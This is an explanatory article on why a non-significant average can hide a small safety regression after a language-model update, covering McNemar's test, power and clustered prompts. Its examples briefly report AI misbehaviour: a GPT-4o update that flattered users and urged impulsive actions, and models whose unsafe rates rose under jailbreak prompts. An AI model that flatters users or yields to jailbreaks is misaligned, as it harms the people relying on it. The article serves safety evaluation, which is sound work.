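# Why a null average result can hide a small safety regression after a model update

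## What "no effect on safety" means after a model update

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets by training. A model update is any change to a deployed model that could alter its behaviour. The change may be new weights, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory) or a new serving setup, meaning the software, hardware and standing instructions around the weights. Even small changes can affect how well a model works. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added an instruction asking Claude for shorter answers. It withdrew the instruction four days later because, combined with other prompt changes, it had made the model write worse code.

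An update meant to improve speed, tone or coding skill can also change how often the model helps with something harmful. Developers therefore rerun their safety evaluations, and they often report that nothing got worse. They usually base this on a null result, which means that they found no statistically significant difference between the old and new versions. They can get a null result even when the new version is slightly less safe.

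### From prompts to an unsafe rate

A safety evaluation uses a set of prompts, typically requests that a model should refuse or handle with care. The developer runs the model on each prompt, and a judge, which can be another language model, a rule or a person, labels each response safe or unsafe. The unsafe rate is the share of prompts whose responses are labeled unsafe. When OpenAI compared the August 15 and October 3, 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model, it used language models as judges and instead reported the share of responses that did not break its content policies.

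An unsafe rate means little on its own, because developers choose hard prompts on purpose. The main test set in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) consists of cases that earlier models had not handled well, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The difference between two versions is more informative. Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluation scores in general make sense mainly in relation to other models' scores. Everything except the model also has to stay the same. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across its successive reports because policies, judges and datasets change over time.

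Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major laboratory now publishes results from these comparisons before deployment as evidence that a model is safe enough to release, and that regulators have begun to treat them as the main factual basis for oversight. Laboratories and regulators want to rule out a safety regression, meaning a real rise in the unsafe rate after an update, over all prompts or within one kind of prompt. The word "real" is needed because measured rates move a little even when nothing has changed.

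### An example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose a developer runs the same 1,000 harmful prompts through both versions of a model and gets the following counts.

| Version | Unsafe responses | Unsafe rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 of 1,000 | 4.0% | 0.62 points |
| New | 52 of 1,000 | 5.2% | 0.70 points |

The rate has risen by 1.2 percentage points, a 30% increase over the starting rate. Over a million requests of the same kind, that would mean 12,000 more unsafe responses.

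The rise could still be due to which prompts were chosen. Miller proposes treating an evaluation's prompts as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible prompts. A different draw would have produced somewhat different counts, and the standard error in the last column measures how far a rate typically falls from the population's rate as a result. For yes/no labels it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the unsafe rate and n is the number of prompts.

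The simplest way to compare the versions is an unpaired test, which treats the two runs as if they came from separate sets of prompts. The standard error of the difference is then the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here √(0.62² + 0.70²), or about 0.94 points. The observed difference of 1.2 points is 1.28 times as large. By convention a difference has to reach 1.96 standard errors to count as statistically significant, so this one falls well short, and the developer could truthfully write "no significant change". (Because both versions answered the same prompts, a paired method such as McNemar's test would make better use of the data.)

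### What the test does and does not establish

Four ideas from statistics are enough to interpret that result. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines them carefully and lists 25 common ways of getting them wrong.

The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, usually that there is no effect. Here, it is that the old and new versions of the model have the same unsafe rate over the whole population of prompts.

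The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. In the example it is about 0.20, so if the update had changed nothing, roughly one comparison in five would still show a gap of 12 or more unsafe responses in either direction. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" when p is below 0.05. A one-sided test, which counts only increases in unsafe responses, suits a safety question better in some respects, but it gives a p-value of 0.10, which is still not significant.

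The p-value of 0.20 is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the update was harmless. It also doesn't support "no change", because a large p-value shows only that the data would not be surprising under the null hypothesis, and the same data may fit many other hypotheses equally well or better. For example, a true rise of 2.4 points, which would be a 60% increase, is exactly as far from the observed 1.2 points as zero is. Testing that hypothesis with the same standard error also gives a p-value of 0.20, so this evidence gives a developer no better reason to accept "no change" than to accept "up by 60%".

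A 95% confidence interval shows those other hypotheses, because it is the range of effect sizes that the test would not reject. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals computed this way will contain the true effect. In the example, the interval runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 3.0 points, which includes both no change and an unsafe rate three quarters higher than before.

Power is the probability, calculated before seeing the data, that a test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. If the true unsafe rates were 4.0% before the update and 5.2% after it, an unpaired comparison with 1,000 prompts would have about 25% power, so about three in four such evaluations would return a null result despite a real 30% rise. Power is useful for planning an evaluation, but Greenland and colleagues caution that power calculated afterwards from the observed difference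 only restates the p-value, and that the confidence interval should be used once the data are in.

Medical research has suffered from confusing "not significant" with "no difference". *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had reported calculating that they needed 1,800. If the difference they cared about existed, the trial had only a 5% chance of reaching significance, no higher than the conventional false-positive rate. The confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points, but the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective. The article also describes pooled data from 24 trials, which showed that clot-dissolving drugs cut deaths after a heart attack by 22%. Only five of those trials had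 been significant on their own, and the treatment's value went unrecognised for a long time.

Readers make this mistake partly because of how authors present results. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistics. In research on Australian university students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. Safety reports encourage this mistake when they equate a non-significant difference with similar performance, as OpenAI does in writing that a new model performs "comparably (i.e., no statistically significant difference)".

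### Three ways a regression can hide

A regression can go unnoticed because the test is too weak to find it, because opposite changes cancel in the average, or because the labels or the prompts miss the behaviour that changed.

The test in the 1,000-prompt example has too little statistical power, and many public test sets are even smaller. Kaur estimated the power of eight evaluation suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts, to detect a halving of the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5%. Their power ranged from about 15% to 59%, below the customary target of 80%. These figures depend on the assumed unsafe rate, and half of the suites had adequate power when Kaur assumed a rate of 8%. The lower rate is more relevant for models that already fail rarely. Adding prompts would increase power, but cost limits how many can be added.

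Adding more prompts does not help when improvements and regressions cancel out in the average. Suppose an update makes a model stricter about weapons and laxer about fraud, so that 30 prompts move from unsafe to safe and another 30 move from safe to unsafe. The unsafe rate does not change, and it would not change on a set ten times larger with the same mix. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) includes results for a small Llama model before and after a safety-training method called MPO, on 313 harmful prompts in each of eight languages. Unsafe responses fell in seven languages, including from 149 to 78 in Japanese, but rose from 109 to 135 in Hebrew. The average improved, but if the gains in the other languages had been small enough, it would have stayed flat despite the same regression for Hebrew speakers.

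Finally, an evaluation may fail to measure the regression at all. The judge may overlook a new form of unsafe response, such as harmful instructions that follow a polite disclaimer, or the prompts may not test the affected behaviour. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI admitted that its evaluations before the release had generally looked good. It had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, according to a further passage in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, and running ten times as many prompts on other subjects would not have revealed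 the problem. InfoQ (2026) reported a similar failure with coding quality at Anthropic in 2026, when the evaluation suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop that followed changes to the prompt.

Kaur lists three conditions that an evaluation must meet before it supports a claim about deployment: enough statistical power, test prompts that represent real use, and results that carry over to prompts outside the set. A test with too little power fails the first condition, and prompts that miss the behaviour fail one or both of the others. Even when all three hold, improvements on some prompts can cancel regressions on others, since a large and perfectly representative set may still have an average change of zero.

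### Random variation and systematic change

If the 12 extra unsafe responses in the example were noise, a fresh set of prompts would be about as likely to favour the new version as the old. A systematic change appears in the same direction when the developer runs the evaluation again, or keeps appearing on the same kind of prompt.

Google's open-weight Gemma models are a large, visible example. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) measured how often an automated search for attack prompts succeeded against successive generations. Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 every time the search was repeated from a different random starting point, and attacks on it succeeded 33.7% of the time. The increase was concentrated in cybercrime and misinformation, while harassment stayed near zero in every generation. The success rate fell to 12.3% with Gemma 4. The study suggests that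 adding image input to Gemma 3 disturbed its safety training, but it leaves open other explanations, including a different mix of training data and a more capable model that gave the search more to find. A new generation is also a much bigger change than a routine update.

The same two signs, repetition and concentration, can reveal a regression far too small to stand out in a total. The 12 additional unsafe responses are probably noise if they are scattered over every topic and disappear on a second run. If all 12 concern self-harm and recur on every run, the developer has found a fault. The unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.20 in both cases because it uses only the two totals, 40 and 52.

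## Comparing two versions on the same prompts: McNemar's test

The totals of 40 and 52 don't show which prompts drew the unsafe responses. The developer can make a paired comparison by putting the two labels for each prompt side by side and counting the prompts on which they differ. *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) gave formulas for judging the difference between two percentages that come from the same people or items. Researchers still use the resulting test, for example to compare patients before and after a treatment.

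### The table of old and new labels

A flip is a prompt whose label differs between the versions. The number of worsening flips, from safe to unsafe, is b, and the number of improving flips, from unsafe to safe, is c. The following counts are one set that fits the totals in the example.

| | New version safe | New version unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 930 | 30 (b) | 960 |
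| Old version unsafe | 18 (c) | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 948 | 52 | 1,000 |

The new version failed on 30 prompts that the old one had handled safely (b), and it safely handled 18 prompts that the old one had failed (c). The flip rate, (b + c)/n, is 48 in 1,000, or 4.8%. The net change, (b − c)/n, is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 percentage points.

The same totals also fit an update with only 20 flips, 16 worsening and 4 improving. Then 36 prompts are unsafe under both versions and 944 are safe under both. The old version still has 36 + 4 = 40 unsafe responses and the new one 36 + 16 = 52. We call the earlier possibility the 48-flip result and this one the 20-flip result.

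### Why the agreements drop out

In the 48-flip result, the old version's unsafe total is 22 + c and the new version's is 22 + b. Subtracting the old total from the new cancels the 22 shared failures and leaves b − c. The 930 prompts that both versions handled safely are in neither total. The difference therefore depends only on the prompts where the versions disagree.

Agreements still affect how large the change looks as a percentage. If the developer added 10,000 easy prompts that both versions handle safely, the same 12 extra failures would be spread over 11,000 prompts, and the net change would shrink from 1.2 points to about 0.1. The evidence that the update made things worse would be as strong as before.

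Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses this fact in a procedure for approving model updates. When two models make the same prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so the error rate cannot change by more than the rate at which they disagree. A developer can count disagreements on live traffic without labelling it, and can approve the update at once if they are rare enough. In replayed tests, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. The guarantee applies to predictions such as categories, and Balachandran excludes open-ended text scored by a judge. For a chatbot, the judge has to label both responses before the developer can count flips, and the limit then applies to the judge's labels. For example, if 20 of 1,000 prompts flip, the measured unsafe rate cannot have changed by more than 2 percentage points.

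### From flips to a test statistic

To derive the test, give each prompt a score of +1 for a worsening flip, −1 for an improving flip and 0 for an agreement. The average score is the net change. Now let P_b and P_c be the probabilities that a prompt drawn from the whole population is a worsening or an improving flip. The expected score is P_b − P_c. The squared score is 1 for any flip and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is P_b + P_c. A variance is the expected square minus the square of the expected value, which gives

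P_b + P_c − (P_b − P_c)².

If the update left the unsafe rate unchanged, P_b equals P_c and the last term disappears. The variance of a single score is then simply the probability of a flip. The developer estimates that probability by (b + c)/n, and averaging over n independent prompts divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the net change is √(b + c)/n. Dividing the net change by this standard error gives

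z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

in which n has cancelled. Its square, (b − c)²/(b + c), is McNemar's statistic. When there is no true change and flips are reasonably numerous, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and it exceeds 3.84 (the square of 1.96) about 5% of the time.

The 48-flip result gives 12²/48 = 3.0 and a p-value of 0.083. The 20-flip result gives 12²/20 = 7.2 and a p-value of 0.007. The net change is 12 in both, but 12 is a larger imbalance among 20 flips than among 48.

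The unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.20 because it only added the variances of the two unsafe rates. The variance of a difference is the sum of the variances minus twice the covariance. Prompts that make one version fail are usually more likely to make the other fail, so the covariance is positive and leaving it out makes the standard error too large. The unpaired standard error of 0.94 points would be right if the two versions failed independently. With 40 and 52 failures in 1,000 prompts, that would mean only about 2 shared failures and 88 flips.

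For a confidence interval, the developer uses the full variance formula, which does not assume zero change. The standard error is 0.69 points for the 48-flip result and 0.45 points for the 20-flip result. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 2.6 for the 48-flip result, and from a rise of 0.3 points to a rise of 2.1 for the 20-flip result. Pairing narrows both intervals, but the 48-flip result is still compatible with no change and with the unsafe rate rising by more than half.

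### The exact test, with one side or two

The chi-square approximation can be poor when there are few flips. The exact form of the test avoids it by treating the number of flips as fixed and using only their direction. If the update left the unsafe rate unchanged, each flip is equally likely to be worsening or improving, so the number of worsening flips follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability ½.

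For the 20-flip result, the one-sided p-value is the chance of 16 or more heads in 20 tosses. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, 6,196 have at least 16 heads, so the p-value is 0.006. The two-sided p-value also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, which doubles it to 0.012. For the 48-flip result, the exact p-values are 0.056 one-sided and 0.11 two-sided.

A one-sided test has more power to find a regression than a two-sided test at the same 5% threshold, because the full 5% false-alarm rate is used for regressions instead of being split between both directions. But it cannot support a claim that the update made the model safer. The developer also has to decide to use it before seeing the counts. Choosing the direction after seeing them raises the effective threshold to 10%.

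A less obvious drawback of the exact test is that it is stricter than its nominal level. Counts are whole numbers, so the p-value often cannot fall close to 5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-positive rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs each. At a nominal 5%, the exact test's rate averaged only 2.0%. The chi-square version averaged 4.3% and sometimes exceeded 5%, but never 5.4%. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts half the probability of the observed count from the one-sided exact p-value. Its rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

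Their examples include a trial of 161 myeloma patients, in which complete responses rose from 65 to 75 after further treatment: 16 patients gained a complete response and 6 lost one. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.053 and the mid-p test gives 0.035, so only the mid-p result is significant at the 5% threshold. The choice of test matters in a safety evaluation because a test that is stricter than its stated threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more regressions.

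| Version of the test | 30 worsening, 18 improving | 16 worsening, 4 improving |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, two-sided | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| Mid-p, two-sided | 0.085 | 0.007 |
| Exact, one-sided | 0.056 | 0.006 |
| Mid-p, one-sided | 0.043 | 0.004 |

The 20-flip result is significant under every version of the test. The 48-flip result falls on either side of 0.05 depending on the version, so it is better to choose the version in advance and publish the counts along with the verdict. With very few flips, even a completely one-sided result can fail to reach significance. If the two model versions differ on five prompts and the new one is worse on all five, the two-sided exact p-value is 0.06.

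### What the two totals leave open

If the old version fails 40 prompts and the new version fails 52, there could be anywhere from 12 to 92 flips. With 12 flips, the new version repeats all 40 old failures and adds 12, and the two-sided exact p-value is 0.0005. With 92, the two versions have no failures in common and the p-value is about 0.25. The result is significant only if there are 30 flips or fewer (the next possible count is 32, because b − c is 12 and the total must therefore be even).

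A reader who sees only the two unsafe rates and the number of prompts can run only the unpaired test, which usually errs towards "no significant change", so they cannot tell whether the evaluation found a regression. Miller recommends that developers who compare models publish the differences, the paired standard errors and the correlations between scores. For yes/no labels, readers can calculate all of these if the usual table also includes b and c.

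### Small accuracy losses in quantized models

A large study of accuracy shows the benefit of pairing most clearly. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used the one-sided exact test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model had made it less accurate. The study ran six public benchmarks, with a total of 25,282 questions, on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and on quantized variants of it. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the study excluded the mathematics questions because of a scoring fault, leaving 20,282. Here b counts questions that the original answered correctly and the variant got wrong, and c counts the reverse.

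| Model and what was quantized | b | c | Accuracy drop | Flip rate | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, weights to 4 bits | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 points | 12.6% | below 0.000001 |
| 8B, cache and attention to 8 bits | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 points | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 8B, weights and activations to FP8 | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 points | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| 70B, weights and activations to 8 bits | 485 | 362 | 0.61 points | 4.2% | 0.00001 |
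| 70B, cache and attention to 8 bits | 453 | 395 | 0.29 points | 4.2% | 0.025 |

(The cache stores intermediate results that the model reuses as it writes, activations are the numbers passing through the model, and FP8 is an 8-bit number format.)

Engineers often judge such changes by rule of thumb. Kübler and colleagues took one such rule from Dutta and colleagues, who had described accuracy differences of up to 2% as negligible. All five variants in the table would have passed under that rule, but the paired test flagged four of them.

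The 0.79-point drop on the 8B model is convincing because it is about four times its paired standard error of 0.19 points. An unpaired calculation from the same accuracies gives a standard error of about 0.44 points, too large for the drop to reach two-sided significance. The evidence for the 0.29-point drop on the 70B model is much weaker. Its two-sided p-value is about 0.05, and one of the study's methods for combining separate benchmarks gave 0.076. The study also tested many variants and flagged any with at least one of three p-values below 0.05, so an occasional false alarm would not be surprising.

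The flip rate alone is a poor sign of a regression. The FP8 variant of the 8B model changed 2,201 results, almost as many as the variant with the quantized cache, but the changes went equally in both directions. Kübler and colleagues also took a rule from Dutta and colleagues that flags any flip rate of 5% or more. This rule would have rejected the harmless FP8 variant and passed both damaged 70B variants. Even an identical rerun can flip a few answers.

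Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip, since questions on which both versions agree take compute but don't help detect a difference. They ran the original 8B model ten times, with some randomness in its answers, on the 12,032 questions of one benchmark. It got 5,604 of them either always right or always wrong. Without those questions, the benchmark still captured 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that the quantized cache had caused. This method works well when the damage is spread thinly over borderline questions. It is riskier for safety, because it would discard prompts that the old version refused every time, and a new fault could appear on them.

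### From accuracy to safety labels

The same arithmetic applies here, since McNemar's test needs only two yes/no labels for each prompt. But the earlier comparison's sensitivity came largely from its number of questions, so a smaller prompt set would be less sensitive. On 1,000 prompts with the same flip rates, the 0.79-point drop would appear as about 49 worsening flips against 41 improving ones, and the 0.29-point drop as about 22 against 20. Neither difference would be close to statistically significant.

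The gain from pairing can also be smaller. Kübler and colleagues calculate that an unpaired test overstates the standard error by a factor of 2.2 when accuracy is near 50% and about 10% of answers flip. Unsafe responses are usually much rarer than wrong answers, so the unpaired standard error is already smaller, and the gain depends on how many failures the two versions share. In the example, the factor is 2.1 for the 20-flip result but 1.4 for the 48-flip result.

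The accuracy findings are also limited evidence about safety. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) applied the exact two-sided test directly to safety labels. It tested a common way to speed up mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks. The method uses only about two thirds of the subnetworks the model would normally select. Each model responded to 472 harmful requests with and without this change, and another language model judged the responses.

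The effect was large for Qwen1.5-MoE when the requests came with a jailbreak, in this case text telling the model not to refuse. The unsafe rate rose from 46.6% to 65.0%, with 101 worsening flips. The net rise of 87 implies only 14 improving ones. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 2.4 points. Using 4-bit weights in the same model instead lowered GSM8K accuracy by slightly more, 3.0 points, but also lowered the unsafe rate under the jailbreak by 8.5 points, with 17 worsening flips and 57 improving ones. Judged by accuracy alone, the two changes would have looked about equally harmful.

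### Where the test stops working

McNemar's statistic depends only on how many labels flip in each direction. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also gave Qwen1.5-MoE the 472 requests without a jailbreak. Using fewer subnetworks changed 28 labels, 14 in each direction, so the statistic was zero and the p-value was 1. A rerun of the unmodified model changed only 9 labels, which suggests that using fewer subnetworks altered the model's behaviour on specific requests. The test cannot detect a change like this, in which equal numbers of labels worsen and improve.

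The derivation also assumed that prompts are independent. Safety test sets often break this assumption by including the same request in several wordings, since a version that fails on one wording will probably fail on the others. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the 20-flip result are 200 requests in five wordings each. Suppose also that the 16 worsening flips come from four requests, with four flips each, and the 4 improving flips come from four other requests. Then four requests got worse and four got better, which is much weaker evidence of a regression than 16 independent flips against 4.

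Medical researchers meet the same problem when each participant answers several questions. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* warns that the ordinary test then understates the standard error, and uses a correction by Durkalski and colleagues. For each group of related answers, the correction divides the net change by the number of answers in the group. The test statistic is the square of the sum of these values divided by the sum of their squares. If every group contains one prompt, this equals McNemar's statistic. In the five-wording example, the statistic falls from 7.2 to 144/68, or about 2.1, and the p-value rises from 0.007 to about 0.15.

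Another remedy is to use Miller's formulas for standard errors that are both paired and clustered, which account for related prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes estimating uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues presented each request plainly and in two jailbreak templates, but tested each presentation separately, so each request counted only once per test.

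Repeated runs of the same prompt are an extreme case of dependence. Suppose a developer runs the 48-flip evaluation three times, gets identical labels each time and counts every run as new data. The totals rise to 90 worsening flips and 54 improving ones, McNemar's statistic triples from 3.0 to 9.0, and the p-value falls from 0.083 to 0.003, even though the developer has learned nothing new. Kübler and colleagues point out that enough such repeats can make the p-value arbitrarily small.

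Repeats are still useful when a model's responses vary, but the developer has to combine them into one score per prompt, such as the share of ten responses that are unsafe. McNemar's test can't use such a score because it takes a single yes/no label per prompt from each version. If a prompt goes from one unsafe response in ten to four in ten, a majority vote labels both versions safe and the change disappears. A change in severity can disappear in the same way when a judge grades harm on a scale and the developer reduces the grade to safe or unsafe.

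For graded scores, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. The test takes the difference between the two versions' scores on each prompt and averages these differences. If the update made no difference, the two scores on each prompt could equally well have been swapped, so the test reverses the sign of each difference at random and recalculates the average, many thousands of times. The p-value is essentially the share of these averages that are at least as bad as the real one. For yes/no labels, the results almost match McNemar's exact test, with p-values of 0.219 and 0.220 in one simulation.

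When answers have graded scores, the permutation test can find changes that yes/no labels hide. In a simulation with a small true loss, the test gave a p-value of 0.007, while counting only which version scored higher on each item gave 0.073. Kübler and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and graded each answer by how closely its wording matched a correct one. The average score fell from 59.2% to 58.2%. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.001, compared with 0.047 when they first reduced each score to pass or fail.

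## The smallest regression a test can detect

The developer applies McNemar's test after an evaluation, but needs to know beforehand how small a regression it can reliably detect. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true change that the test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. In the 1,000-prompt example with 48 flips, the MDE is about 1.9 percentage points, almost half the original unsafe rate of 4.0%.

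### Deriving the formula

If an update changes nothing, the measured net change has a standard error of √(flip rate/n), or 0.69 points for the 48-flip result, so the two-sided threshold of 1.96 standard errors is 1.36 points.

Now suppose the update really does raise the unsafe rate. The measured net change then centres on the true rise, with almost the same standard error. If the true rise were exactly 1.36 points, about half of all evaluations would land below the threshold and miss it. To be found 80% of the time, the true rise has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed value has an 80% chance of exceeding a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. Adding the two distances gives

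MDE = (z for the significance level + z for power) × √(flip rate/n).

The multiplier is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, so the MDE is 1.9 points at the flip rate in the 48-flip result and 1.25 points at the flip rate in the 20-flip result. A one-sided test replaces 1.96 with 1.64, which lowers the 1.9-point MDE to 1.7 points. Keeping the test two-sided but requiring 90% power raises the MDE from 1.9 to 2.2 points.

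Solving for n gives the number of prompts needed to detect a chosen change δ:

n = (z for the significance level + z for power)² × flip rate/δ².

The squared multiplier is about 7.85. Because δ is also squared, halving the minimum detectable effect (MDE) takes four times as many prompts. At a flip rate of 4.8%, a developer needs about 2,600 prompts to detect a rise of 1.2 percentage points, and about 23,500 to detect a rise of 0.4 points, which is a tenth of the original unsafe rate.

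| Flip rate | MDE with 500 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 5,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 points | 1.3 points | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 4.8% | 2.7 points | 1.9 points | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 10% | 4.0 points | 2.8 points | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 5.6 points | 4.0 points | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |

The formula is an approximation, but it works well on real data when many labels flip. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) took three pairs of models from a public leaderboard, calculated how many questions would give 80% power for each pair, and drew 1,000 random samples of that size. McNemar's test found the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. In separate simulations with 500 questions, the exact version of the test had a median power of 76%, slightly below the 80% the formula predicted. The approximation is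 less reliable when unsafe responses are so rare that hardly any labels flip.

### Why a higher flip rate hides the same change

The same net change of 12 was stronger evidence among 20 flips than among 48 because unrelated flips add noise, as extra coin tosses would. The numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 7 (the square root of 48) in 48 fair tosses, and by about 4.5 in 20.

Power falls sharply as more labels flip. Suppose an update truly raises the unsafe rate by 1.2 points. A paired test on 1,000 prompts would detect this about 77% of the time if 2% of labels flipped, but only 41% of the time if 4.8% did. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents stay within what they are authorised to do, reports that the minimum detectable effect (MDE) on its fairly small set of tasks is about 18.5 points with 10 flips and 42.4 points with 45.

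With the number of pairs fixed, more flips let a test detect a milder imbalance between the two directions, but they also raise the smallest difference in refusal rates it can detect. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, planned a test of whether models refuse one social group's requests more often than another's, using 50 pairs of otherwise identical requests. With 9 flips, their test has 80% power only if the true split between the two directions is at least 91 to 9. With 20 flips, a split of 80 to 20 is enough. But because that split applies to more pairs, the smallest detectable difference in refusal rates rises from about 15 points to 24.

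The developer does not know the flip rate until both versions have run, so they have to assume one when planning the test. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) suggest measuring agreement between the models on a separate validation set, predicting it from past comparisons, or assuming a middling value. The first method worked very well on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, where agreement rates between submitted models on the validation questions had a 0.99 correlation with those on the test questions. For a safety evaluation, a developer could start with the flip rates of earlier updates. Without any, they could cautiously assume that the two versions fail independently. At an unsafe rate of 4%, this gives a flip rate of about 7.7% and an MDE of 2.5 points on 1,000 prompts.

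Card and colleagues applied such estimates to GLUE, then a standard collection of language tests. On its three smallest test sets, the average improvement that papers had claimed was well below the MDE. One of these, MRPC, had 1,725 items and an estimated MDE of 1.62 points, but the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points. The estimates are approximate because they came from a statistical regression on ten strong models' predictions, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

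They also simulated a case with 500 items, a 10% flip rate and a true gain of 2 points, and found that the test had about 25% power. When the test did reach significance, the measured gain was on average 1.9 times the true one, because only an unusually large measured difference could cross the threshold. A small safety evaluation likewise misses most small regressions and tends to overstate the size of those it detects.

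### Several responses per prompt

Averaging several responses to each prompt into one score reduces the noise from randomness in the model's responses. Miller gives a version of the sample-size formula that shows how much this helps:

n = (z for the significance level + z for power)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ².

K_A and K_B are the numbers of responses per prompt from versions A and B. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a single response around its version's average for that prompt, averaged over prompts. Each version has some underlying chance of responding unsafely to a given prompt, and ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two versions' chances. With one yes/no response per prompt from each version, the three terms add up to almost exactly the flip rate, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

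Only the σ² terms shrink as K grows. In Miller's worked case there are 198 questions, both σ² terms are 1/6 and ω² is 1/9. Going from one response per question to ten lowers the MDE from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited responses could not take it below about 6.6 points, because ω² remains. (The stated assumptions, uniformly spread question difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, actually imply an ω² of 1/12. That would make the two figures about 12.9 and 6.8 points, and the lesson would be the same.)

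Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. For a single model's score under the same assumptions, Miller calculates that, compared with one response per question, two responses remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and six remove five ninths, with the reduction approaching a limit of two thirds as more are added.

A developer can estimate how much sampling more responses per prompt would help by running the old version twice. The share of labels that differ between the two runs is twice σ_A². Suppose 3% of labels change when either version is rerun. Then 3 percentage points of the 4.8% flip rate in the 48-flip result are noise, and the other 1.8 reflect lasting differences. Sampling ten responses per prompt would cut the MDE from 1.9 points to 1.3.

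That would take 10,000 responses from each version. Using them on 10,000 different prompts instead would give an MDE of 0.6 points, because new prompts average out the lasting differences as well as the noise. So repeats make most sense when good prompts are scarce or take a lot of work to write.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. In a simple true/false test, a model with a 40% chance of answering "true" at the normal setting would always answer "false" at temperature zero. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, rounding them to 0 or 1 triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Temperature zero can also hide a regression, as a majority vote can. If a prompt's chance of an unsafe response rises after the update but stays below half, the prompt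 could look safe under both versions.

### Groups of related prompts

Variants of one request tend to flip together, so each one adds less information than an unrelated prompt would. Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between the old-to-new changes of two prompts in the same group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective number of prompts. The MDE grows by the square root of the design effect.

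If 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates with 10 variants each, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the set is equivalent to about 270 independent prompts. At the flip rate of the 48-flip result, this nearly doubles the MDE, from 1.9 to 3.7 points. Writing ten more variants of each template would raise the effective number of prompts only to about 300, and adding more variants could never raise it above 333. Writing 100 more templates with 10 variants each would double it to about 540.

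The value of ρ varies widely between test sets. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for grouping, using Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each text passage, the grouped standard error was three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Those figures are for a single model's score. In a paired comparison, a passage's difficulty cancels out if it is the same for both models, so grouping can raise the standard error less. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) compared ways of choosing which frames of a video to show a model. The test set had three questions per video, and accounting for this grouping raised the standard errors by at most 2%.

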